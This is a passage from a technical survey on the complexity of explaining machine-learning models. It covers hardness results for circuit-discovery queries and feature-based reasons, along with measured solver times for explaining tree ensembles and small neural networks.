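The hardness proofs of Barceló and colleagues all work for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so shallow and deep networks get the same labels, such as NP-hard. To compare the two, they study MCR with the budget as the parameter. They limit each weight and bias to a number of digits at most logarithmic in the number of neurons, which rules out the huge weights of the Subset Sum construction.

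The comparison uses the W(Maj)-hierarchy, a variant of the W-hierarchy whose logical circuits contain only majority gates. Its class W(Maj)[t] corresponds roughly to circuits of depth t. For every t ≥ 1, MCR on networks with 3t + 3 layers is W(Maj)[t]-hard and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7].

MCR is in W(Maj)[10] for networks with six layers and W(Maj)[11]-hard for networks with 36 layers. If W(Maj)[11] is strictly larger than W(Maj)[10], six-layer networks are therefore more interpretable than 36-layer networks in the complexity sense. The general result compares networks with 3t + 3 layers to networks with 9t + 27 layers, and this example is the case t = 1.

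| Shallower network | Deeper network needed for a separation |
|---|---|
| 6 layers | 36 layers |
| 9 layers | 45 layers |
| 33 layers | 117 layers |

The result doesn't separate six layers from twelve, and it assumes that the hierarchy is strict, which nobody has proved.

It also doesn't show that shallow networks take less time to explain. The earlier reduction from Dominating Set shows that MCR is W[2]-hard in the budget even for networks with one hidden layer and weights of 1 and −1. Each vertex has a hidden neuron that is 1 if neither the vertex nor any neighbour is chosen, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 when all these neurons are 0. An FPT algorithm is therefore unlikely at any depth, but the XP search through small sets of features works at every depth.

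### Queries about neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by its internal parts rather than its input features, and they spend much of their work searching for circuits. In this field, a circuit is a subset of the network's neurons together with the connections between them. Researchers hope that a small circuit produces a given behaviour, so that people can study it separately from the rest of the network.

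Adolfi and colleagues turn this search into precise queries for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of the kind described above. They treat each neuron as a unit, and removing a neuron means setting its value to 0. A local query concerns a given input or a finite set of inputs, and a global query concerns all possible inputs. Most of the queries have a size limit:

- Sufficient circuit: can a few neurons on their own reproduce the network's output?
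- Ablation: can removing a few neurons change the output?
- Clamping: can fixing a few neurons at a given value change the output?
- Patching: can copying a few neurons' values from a run on input y make the network give y's output on other inputs?
- Necessary circuit: is there a small set of neurons that shares a member with every sufficient circuit?
- Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given set H?
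- Gnostic neurons: are there enough neurons that reach a threshold on every input in one list and stay below it on every input in another?

They report the following classes. Pi-2 contains the problems of Sigma-2 with the yes and no answers swapped.

| Query | Local | Global | With small parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete | W[1]-hard |
| Ablation, clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | W[1]-hard |
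| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | W[2]-hard |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | NP-hard, in Sigma-2 | W[1]-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Pi-2 | coW[1]-hard |
| Gnostic neurons | P | open | – |

The first row resembles CSR and MSR. We can check a circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs means deciding whether two networks ever disagree, which is coNP-hard. The global query is to find a circuit that passes this second check. If the network has only a constant number of inputs, we can run all of them, and the global query drops to NP.

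The entry for global robustness can be sharpened to coNP-complete, because one input and one set of removed neurons are enough to refute a claim of robustness, and a computer can check them quickly.

Counting sufficient circuits is #P-complete in the local case and #P-hard in the global case. The count would indicate how likely a search is to find one by chance.

### From cliques to circuits

Adolfi and colleagues prove the hardness of finding a small sufficient circuit by a reduction from Clique. Given a graph and a number k, the network has four layers:

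- one input neuron, which is set to 1;
- one neuron per vertex, which copies the input;
- one neuron per edge, which adds up the neurons for its two ends and subtracts 1;
- one output neuron, which outputs 1 if the edge neurons add up to at least k(k − 1)/2.

An edge neuron is active only if both endpoints of its edge are in the circuit. We can assume that the graph has at least k(k − 1)/2 edges, since otherwise it has no clique of size k. The full network then outputs 1.

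A circuit that also outputs 1 must contain the input neuron, the output neuron, at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons and the vertex neurons for those edges' endpoints. That many edges touch at least k vertices, and exactly k only if those vertices form a clique. So a sufficient circuit with at most 2 + k + k(k − 1)/2 neurons exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

For example, two graphs on the vertices a, b, c and d have four edges each. The first consists of the triangle a, b, c and an edge from c to d. The second is the square a, b, c, d. Their networks both have ten neurons and output 1. For k = 3, the size limit is eight neurons, and the output neuron needs three active edge neurons.

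| Graph | Vertex neurons kept | Edge neurons kept | Circuit size | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle with extra edge | a, b, c | ab, bc, ac | 8 | 1 |
| Square | a, b, c | ab, bc | 7 | 0 |
| Square | a, b, c, d | ab, bc, cd | 9 | 1 |

In the square, any three edges touch all four vertices, so no circuit of eight neurons is sufficient.

Such a network returns the value of its single input, however large the graph. Every query about its features is trivial, because there is one feature with two possible values. By contrast, the network with two hidden neurons has only four possible circuits when its inputs are left in place, but CSR on its features is coNP-hard. How easy a network is to explain by its features therefore does not determine how easy it is to explain by its circuits, or vice versa.

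### Which limits leave the queries hard

The network in this reduction always has four layers, one input, one output and weights of 1. Finding a small sufficient circuit is therefore NP-hard even when all of these are fixed, and so para-NP-hard when parameterised by depth alone.

Adolfi and colleagues also add the largest bias and the requested circuit's size, depth and width to the parameters, and report W[1]-hardness for all the parameters combined. This hardness result is weaker because the circuit's size is now a parameter. For a fixed size limit u, we can try every set of at most u neurons, so the local query is in XP. The reduction still gives W[1]-hardness because the size limit and the output neuron's bias depend only on k.

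For the other hard queries, the parameters include the network's depth, its number of outputs, its largest weight and the size of the requested set. For ablation, necessary circuits and robustness, they also include the number of inputs.

None of these lists contains the width of the whole network, which grows with the graph in the reduction. If depth and width are both small, the number of neurons is small too, and we can try every subset. This makes the local query for sufficient circuits FPT, but a network with 60 neurons already has about 10^18 subsets.

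Local robustness is manageable if the set H is small, since 2^|H| runs are enough, or about a million for 20 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues say in their text that the FPT result for |H| also covers global robustness, but in their table of results they add the number of inputs as a second parameter. The table is right unless P = NP, because global robustness is coNP-hard even if H contains only one neuron. Suppose the output neuron copies a single neuron h, which is 1 exactly when the input satisfies some formula. Then removing h leaves the output unchanged on every input if and only if the formula has no solution.

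### Settling for less than the smallest circuit

A less demanding query asks for a circuit that reproduces the output, together with one neuron in it whose removal changes the output. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. Its other neurons may be unnecessary.

Local quasi-minimal circuits take polynomial time to find. One method removes neurons in a chosen order. The output is right before any are removed, so if it is wrong once all are gone, there must be a point where removing one more neuron makes it wrong. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 runs for a million neurons. Starting with neurons that look unimportant tends to give smaller circuits.

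In the network for the triangle with an extra edge, suppose the order starts with d and a. Removing d leaves three active edge neurons, so the output stays 1, but also removing a changes the output. The method can return the nine neurons other than d, with a as the neuron that matters. This circuit still includes the edge neuron for cd, although that neuron is now inactive. A similar search finds quasi-minimal patches.

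A minimal circuit, from which we can't remove any set of neurons without changing the output, is harder to guarantee. Unlike adding a feature to a sufficient reason, adding a neuron to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient. Suppose the output is 1 when q − p is at least 0, and the neurons p and q both have the value 1. Removing q changes the output, but removing both p and q does not. A procedure that tests q first will keep it and then remove p. Unless it tests q again, it won't find that q can now be removed too. Adolfi and colleagues list the complexity of finding a minimal circuit of any size as an open problem.

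They use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. A well-known algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023) removes components one at a time when the effect on behaviour is small enough. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve the hard queries on every network unless P = NP, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why some circuits work on the tested inputs but contain unnecessary parts.

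The problem stays hard if we allow slightly larger circuits. Suppose an algorithm always finds a sufficient circuit with at most c more neurons than the smallest one. In the clique network, we can replace each vertex neuron with a chain of c + 1 neurons that pass the value along. If the graph has no clique of size k, a sufficient circuit needs at least one extra vertex, which now adds c + 1 neurons. We could therefore use the algorithm to decide whether the clique exists.

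Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out polynomial-time methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the smallest size. This result alone does not rule out a polynomial-time method with a fixed guarantee, such as always getting within a factor of two.

Their results on probabilistic methods exclude algorithms that err on only a small number of instances. There are exponentially many instances of each size, so an algorithm that fails on one in a million still fails on a very large number of them, and the results don't exclude it.

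### What this implies for trained transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, alternate multilayer perceptrons with layers that move information between positions in the text. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that their results bear on neuron-level circuit discovery in transformers. Their conclusion is reasonable for the architecture as a whole if suitable weights can make a transformer behave like the constructed networks. A full proof would have to deal with normalisation and the connections that bypass layers.

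As with queries about features, worst-case hardness does not show that finding circuits is hard in a particular trained model. The hardness proof builds a graph into the network's wiring, whereas training might produce structure that makes circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because circuit-finding heuristics often disagree with each other or return circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. But a heuristic can also fail on an easy problem, so these failures don't justify their further suggestion that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity.

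Researchers have found circuits that match a model on a test set and then diverge from it on other inputs. They attribute some of these failures to the gap between local and global queries. The gap explains why searching for a globally faithful circuit may take too much computation. But a circuit that nobody has tested on other inputs could fail on them even if both queries were easy.

Practitioners also tend to accept a circuit that recovers most of a model's performance, which is a weaker requirement than in the formal queries. The approximation results allow a larger circuit, but it must still produce the same output as the model. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

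The choice of unit also affects whether exhaustive search is feasible. Circuit discovery has to fix its smallest components in advance, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. At a thousand runs a second, trying every set of up to five heads on one input would take about six days, and trying every set of up to ten would take about 26,000 years. With units as coarse as heads, exhaustive search is therefore possible for very small circuits, but the result does not identify what happens inside a head.

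The same paper warns that different analyses can yield different circuits for one behaviour of a language model. Smallest circuits need not be unique either. If the graph in the clique reduction has four vertices and all six possible edges, it contains four triangles, so the network has four different smallest sufficient circuits for k = 3. Finding one would not show that the others play no part.

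The positive results carry over to transformers more easily than the hardness proofs do. The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit only requires switching components off and running the model, so it works for neurons, attention heads or whole layers.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees and cites the hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues. Unless P = NP, no method can find a smallest sufficient circuit for every network in polynomial time. A more modest aim is to prove that a circuit already found agrees with the full network on every input in a given range. This is a coNP question, like CSR, and does not require a search through all possible circuits.

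## What solvers achieve on hard queries

Hardness results describe the worst instances of a query, so the models people train may be much easier to explain. Since at least 2019, researchers have run SAT solvers and related programs on neural networks, boosted trees and random forests. For tabular data, these programs usually find a subset-minimal sufficient reason within about a second. Listing every closest counterfactual can take much longer, and so can explaining a network that classifies images.

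### From a forest to a formula

A set of features fails to be a sufficient reason exactly when some input agrees with x on the set but gets a different output. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, write a random forest as a logical formula so that a SAT solver can look for such an input. In the simplest case, the formula has one variable for each yes/no feature and one for each tree's vote, and every path from root to leaf becomes a clause.

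The three-tree example from the section on decision trees has the trees "a and b", "b or c" and "c and d", and all features are 1 in the input. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the votes, the formula consists of these clauses:

- Tree 1: if a = 0, then v₁ = 0; if a = 1 and b = 0, then v₁ = 0; if a = 1 and b = 1, then v₁ = 1.
- Tree 2: if b = 1, then v₂ = 1; if b = 0 and c = 1, then v₂ = 1; if b = 0 and c = 0, then v₂ = 0.
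- Tree 3: if c = 0, then v₃ = 0; if c = 1 and d = 0, then v₃ = 0; if c = 1 and d = 1, then v₃ = 1.
- Vote: no two of v₁, v₂ and v₃ are both 1.

The current output is 1, so the vote clauses require an output of 0. To check {a, b}, we fix a and b at 1. The tree clauses then force v₁ and v₂ to be 1, which the vote clauses forbid. No counterexample exists, so {a, b} is a sufficient reason. If we fix only a, the formula has a solution with b = c = 0, so {a} is not sufficient.

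Spelling out the vote like this works only when there are few trees. For 101 trees, it would take one clause for every group of 51, or about 2 × 10^29. Encodings therefore add auxiliary variables that count the votes. Some imitate a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that moves all the yes votes to the front. The majority is then yes exactly when the middle position holds a yes, and the number of clauses grows only slightly faster than the number of trees.

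The thresholds in all the trees divide a numerical feature's range into intervals, and the formula only has to record which interval the value is in. If the trees compare income with 30,000 and 50,000, there are three intervals. The formula for 100 of Izza and Marques-Silva's largest trees, which had depth 8 and 26 classes, had about 29,000 variables and 68,000 clauses.

### One solver call per feature

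We find a subset-minimal sufficient reason by running the discarding procedure and using the solver for each CSR check. This takes four solver calls in the example.

| Feature released | Features still held | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | none | drop a |
| b | c, d | none | drop b |
| c | d | b = c = 0 | keep c |
| d | c | b = d = 0 | keep d |

The result is {c, d}. Only the fixed features change between calls. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a clause that rules out the combination of settings responsible. Because the formula stays the same, these clauses remain valid in later calls, so the solver doesn't have to repeat the work.

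Izza and Marques-Silva prove that recognising a subset-minimal sufficient reason of a random forest is complete for D^P, the class of problems that combine one NP question with one coNP question. Here the coNP question is whether the set of features is sufficient, and the NP question is whether a counterexample exists whichever single feature is dropped.

MSR takes more than one pass through the features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual approach, based on the duality between sufficient and contrastive reasons. The program keeps a list of contrastive reasons, finds a smallest set of features that includes at least one from each, and checks whether this set is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample provides another contrastive reason for the list. In the example, the list might grow to {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, d}. No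 single feature is in all three, but {c, d} includes one from each and is sufficient, so the smallest reason has two features. When the number of trees isn't fixed, the list can become exponentially long.

### Boosted trees and integer programs

Each leaf of a boosted tree has a score, and the class depends on the sum of the scores. Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, encode such models for a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of mandatory clauses while maximising the total weight of the other clauses that hold. The paths of the trees become mandatory clauses and the leaf scores become weights. With some features held fixed, the solver finds the input that maximises another class's score relative to the current one's. If no other class can win, the fixed features are a sufficient reason. They report that this method is at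 least as fast as earlier solver-based methods.

MCR can also be written as an integer program with a 0/1 variable for each leaf, where exactly one variable in each tree is 1. Linear constraints link the leaves to the feature values and require a different class, and the objective is to minimise the number of changed features. One run of the solver then finds a smallest contrastive reason. Parmentier and Vidal (2021) used integer programs of this kind to find closest counterfactuals for tree ensembles.

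### Measured times for tree ensembles

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their encoding on 32 public datasets with 4 to 64 features. They trained forests of 100 trees with depths from 3 to 8 and explained 8,746 predictions on a dual-core laptop. Finding one subset-minimal sufficient reason took less than a second on average for all but three datasets. The table shows the times in seconds for five datasets, including two of the three slow ones.

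| Dataset | Features | Classes | Depth | Average | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ionosphere | 34 | 2 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| magic | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.14 | 2.13 |
| pendigits | 16 | 10 | 6 | 0.94 | 4.11 |
| letter | 16 | 26 | 8 | 1.61 | 6.91 |
| karhunen | 64 | 10 | 5 | 2.78 | 14.64 |

The slow cases were mostly datasets with many classes. For karhunen, about 35 of the 64 calls per prediction found a counterexample, so a typical reason contained 35 features.

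Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) report the most recent measurements in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*. They explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with up to 60 features, allowing five minutes per explanation. The tree ensembles were XGBoost models with 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 or 4. The neural networks had two hidden layers with 16 and 8 neurons.

| Task | Model | Finished | Mean time | Median time |
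|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | XGBoost | 3,755 | 1.53 s | 0.27 s |
| Subset-minimal contrastive reason | XGBoost | 3,755 | 0.78 s | 0.18 s |
| All closest counterfactuals | XGBoost | 3,327 | over 51.9 s | 2.2 s |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | Neural network | 3,755 | 0.24 s | 0.08 s |
| Subset-minimal contrastive reason | Neural network | 3,755 | 0.06 s | 0.03 s |

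The mean time for sufficient reasons in XGBoost is almost six times the median, so a minority of predictions took much longer than the rest. Listing all closest counterfactuals failed to finish within five minutes in 428 cases, or 11%. This task requires finding the smallest number of changes that alters the predicted class, and then every input at that distance with a different class. The completed runs found up to 17,697 such inputs, with a median of 19.

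All the times for sufficient reasons are for finding subset-minimal reasons, not for solving MSR. A subset-minimal reason can be much larger than the smallest one. The same is true of contrastive reasons. For 13% of the XGBoost predictions, the heuristic program DiCE changed fewer features than the subset-minimal contrastive reason, although it changed more on average.

Ignatiev and his co-authors also combine the two kinds of explanation. They find a subset-minimal change that flips the output, then a sufficient reason for the changed input. This reason must contain every changed feature, because otherwise a smaller change would have flipped the output. The other features in the reason are the ones that must stay as they are to guarantee the new output. For XGBoost, the combined explanation took 2.1 seconds on average and left 58% of the features free to vary.

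### Compiling a forest in advance

If we want many explanations of the same forest, converting it once into a form that makes every later query fast can save time. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, do this with trees of depth at most 4. We can then use the converted forest to list all subset-minimal sufficient reasons for a prediction. In the table, conversion times are per class, and the last two columns are averages per prediction.

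| Dataset | Features | Trees | Conversion | Sufficient reasons | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 9 | 100 | 1.1 s | 3 | under 0.001 s |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 37 min | 4 | 0.03 s |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 53 min | 40 | 1.3 s |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 2.6 min | 45 | 0.7 s |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 7.6 min | 761 | 77 s |

Ji and Darwiche converted forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of their 19 datasets. For the other seven they used fewer trees, in one case only nine. They say that SAT and MaxSAT methods can handle more trees, although these methods usually compute one explanation at a time.

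On ionosphere, a prediction has 761 subset-minimal sufficient reasons on average, and the discarding procedure returns only one of them.

### Neural networks

The small networks in the table above were explained with integer programming. The program needs one 0/1 variable for each hidden neuron to record whether its output is positive. With 24 hidden neurons, these variables have at most 2^24, or about 17 million, combinations of values, which helps explain the short running times. The program counts a change of class only if the other class leads by at least 0.0001, so the guarantee has a small tolerance.

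Larger networks need specialised verifiers, which try to prove that no input in a given region changes the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) uses one to explain image classifiers. Its baseline is the discarding procedure, with one verifier query per feature. The paper speeds this up by merging neurons that behave similarly into a smaller network and bounding the error this causes. Any set of features sufficient for the smaller network is then also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to settle a query, the program splits some of the merged neurons.

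| Images | Full network | With merged neurons | Anchors | Anchors' sets that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 208 s | 122 s | 0.6 s | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 31 min | 20 min | 1.2 s | 3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6.5 h | 2.8 h | 0.1 s | 17% |

Anchors is a widely used heuristic that searches for a nearly sufficient set by sampling. It was far faster, but most of the sets it found were not sufficient.

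Even the verified sets give a weaker guarantee than CSR requires. The verifier covers only small changes to each free pixel, so painting over that part of the image could still change the output. The sets are also large. With a limit of 100 seconds, the method fixed an average of 204 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, compared with 409 for the baseline.

### How times depend on the number of trees

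The published times give little evidence of how the number of trees affects running time. Izza and Marques-Silva tried forests of 30 to 200 trees but report times only for forests of 100 trees, a size they chose for accuracy. The XGBoost models have 50 trees per class, so the total number of trees rises with the number of classes, and we can't separate the effects of the two.

In *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write that SAT and MaxSAT methods often fail to scale as the number and depth of trees grow. Two of the three helped develop these methods, so they have no obvious reason to understate them. The paper proposes explaining ensembles of rules instead.

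Ji and Darwiche provide a rare comparison between writing down a forest and making it easy to query. Before the slow conversion described above, they write the forest as a plain circuit that can't yet answer explanation queries quickly. For the segment dataset, this took 0.55 seconds with 15 trees and 324 seconds with 1,000, so the time grew roughly with the 1.5th power of the number of trees. This fits the theory, in which a vote can be written down in polynomial time but answering questions about it is hard. For a segment forest of only 12 trees, producing a circuit that does answer these queries quickly took almost two minutes per class.

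The number of trees matters less when there are few features. Converting 100 trees took about a second on the threeOf9 dataset, which has nine yes/no features. With 34 features, converting 16 trees took more than seven minutes.

None of these experiments directly tests the parameterised predictions. A direct test would keep the features and the total number of leaves constant while dividing the leaves among more and more trees. It would also measure accuracy, since the ensembles might make different decisions. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) comes closest, training 40 models on one dataset, with 10 to 100 trees and depths from 3 to 6. But it studies a related counting problem, and the total number of leaves grows with both the number of trees and their depth.

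Such a test couldn't refute the hardness results, but it could show whether trained forests come close to the worst case.

### Why hard queries can have fast answers

For 100 trees with 32 leaves each, the search through opposing leaves described earlier might have to try around 10^76 combinations for a single group of 51 trees. A solver that answers in a tenth of a second clearly doesn't do this. In the example, two fixed features were enough to settle two votes and produce a contradiction without trial and error. Such shortcuts are probably common in trained trees, because they learn from overlapping data and tend to test the same informative features. The hardness proofs instead use trees whose conditions encode an arbitrary graph or formula. Nobody measured how much each difference contributes in these experiments, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

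Contrastive reasons are probably easy to find in typical cases because MCR is in XP when the budget is the parameter, and a small budget is usually enough in practice. Ji and Darwiche found that, in every dataset they tried, flipping a decision required changing fewer than two features on average. In the XGBoost experiments, the median subset-minimal contrastive reason had one feature. With 60 features and 20 intervals each, there are about 640,000 ways to change one or two features, and trying them all would take less than a second at a million model runs per second.

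Solvers regularly explain ensembles of 50 or more shallow trees, including trees of depth 3. These results also contradict Bassan and colleagues' practical conclusion that an ensemble stays computationally infeasible to interpret even if a practitioner drastically reduces the size of its members. They draw this conclusion from their theorem on small members, which supports it only for the worst case.

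But success on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The datasets have at most 64 features, whereas models of text or genetic data can have thousands. Even if the 21 datasets in the 2026 experiments were a random sample of all tabular datasets, a solver that finished on all 21 could still time out on up to 13% of datasets. An organisation that has to explain every decision by a deadline therefore needs a fallback for when the solver doesn't finish.

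### What approximate reasons give up

Anchors approximates a reason for a prediction by adding conditions to a rule until nearly all sampled inputs that satisfy the rule get the same class. For random forests, Izza and Marques-Silva's exact method was faster than Anchors on 96% of predictions, and Anchors took 14 times as long on average. The main advantage of approximate reasons for forests is that they are shorter than exact ones.

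*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares three kinds of explanation for random forests. A direct explanation lists every condition on the paths that the input follows. A sufficient reason is what remains after a SAT solver removes the unnecessary conditions. Coverage is the share of cases to which an explanation applies.

| Dataset | Conditions: direct | Conditions: sufficient | Conditions: Anchors | Coverage: sufficient | Coverage: Anchors |
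|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast | 65 | 23 | 2 | 9% | 28% |
| compas | 147 | 33 | 3 | 2% | 12% |
| credit australia | 139 | 38 | 3 | 9% | 22% |
| cars | 21 | 5 | 2 | 19% | 21% |

People can read three conditions at a glance, but they can hardly do the same with 33. On these datasets, 98% to 100% of the cases covered by an Anchors rule had the predicted class. A rule can hold for almost every case in a dataset and still have a counterexample among all possible inputs, so this result is consistent with the low figures for images.

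A probabilistic sufficient reason makes the exception rate explicit by requiring only that a set share of completions, such as 95%, keep the same prediction. With 50 free yes/no features, that threshold allows up to 56 trillion exceptions. An applicant who relies on the explanation can't tell whether these are combinations that never occur or include realistic cases to which the sampling distribution gives too little weight.

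The discarding procedure doesn't guarantee a subset-minimal result at a level below 1. One can instead aim for a set from which no single feature can be removed, the idea behind the title of *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023). A smaller set may still exist, but finding it could require removing several features at once.

Sampling makes each check fast. For 100 features, about 41,500 random completions per check are enough to estimate all 100 shares to within 0.01 with 95% confidence overall. One pass takes about four million model runs, or four seconds at a million runs per second. But if the true share is within 0.01 of the required level, the check can give the wrong answer.

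Approximation sacrifices less for contrastive reasons, because one model run is enough to check whether a proposed change works. DiCE found a valid change for 3,754 of the 3,755 XGBoost predictions in about half a second each, losing only the guarantee that the change is as small as possible.

We can also give up minimality but keep the guarantee of sufficiency. The current set in the discarding procedure is sufficient at every step, so we can stop whenever time runs out. Audemard and colleagues (2022) proposed another method for random forests, which looks for a set of features that fixes the votes of a majority of the trees individually. Checking a set only requires pruning each tree, so discarding features one at a time takes polynomial time without a solver. Their 2023 paper uses a similar idea for boosted trees, adding up the worst score that each tree can still give. *Formally Explaining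 Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes the approach for random forests as feasible but notes that listing all explanations remains difficult.

The resulting set can contain irrelevant features. In the first section's vote among "x", "not x" and "y", fixing y alone is sufficient at x = y = 1 but determines only one of the three votes. The majority method needs both x and y, because it checks each tree separately without accounting for the first two votes always cancelling out.
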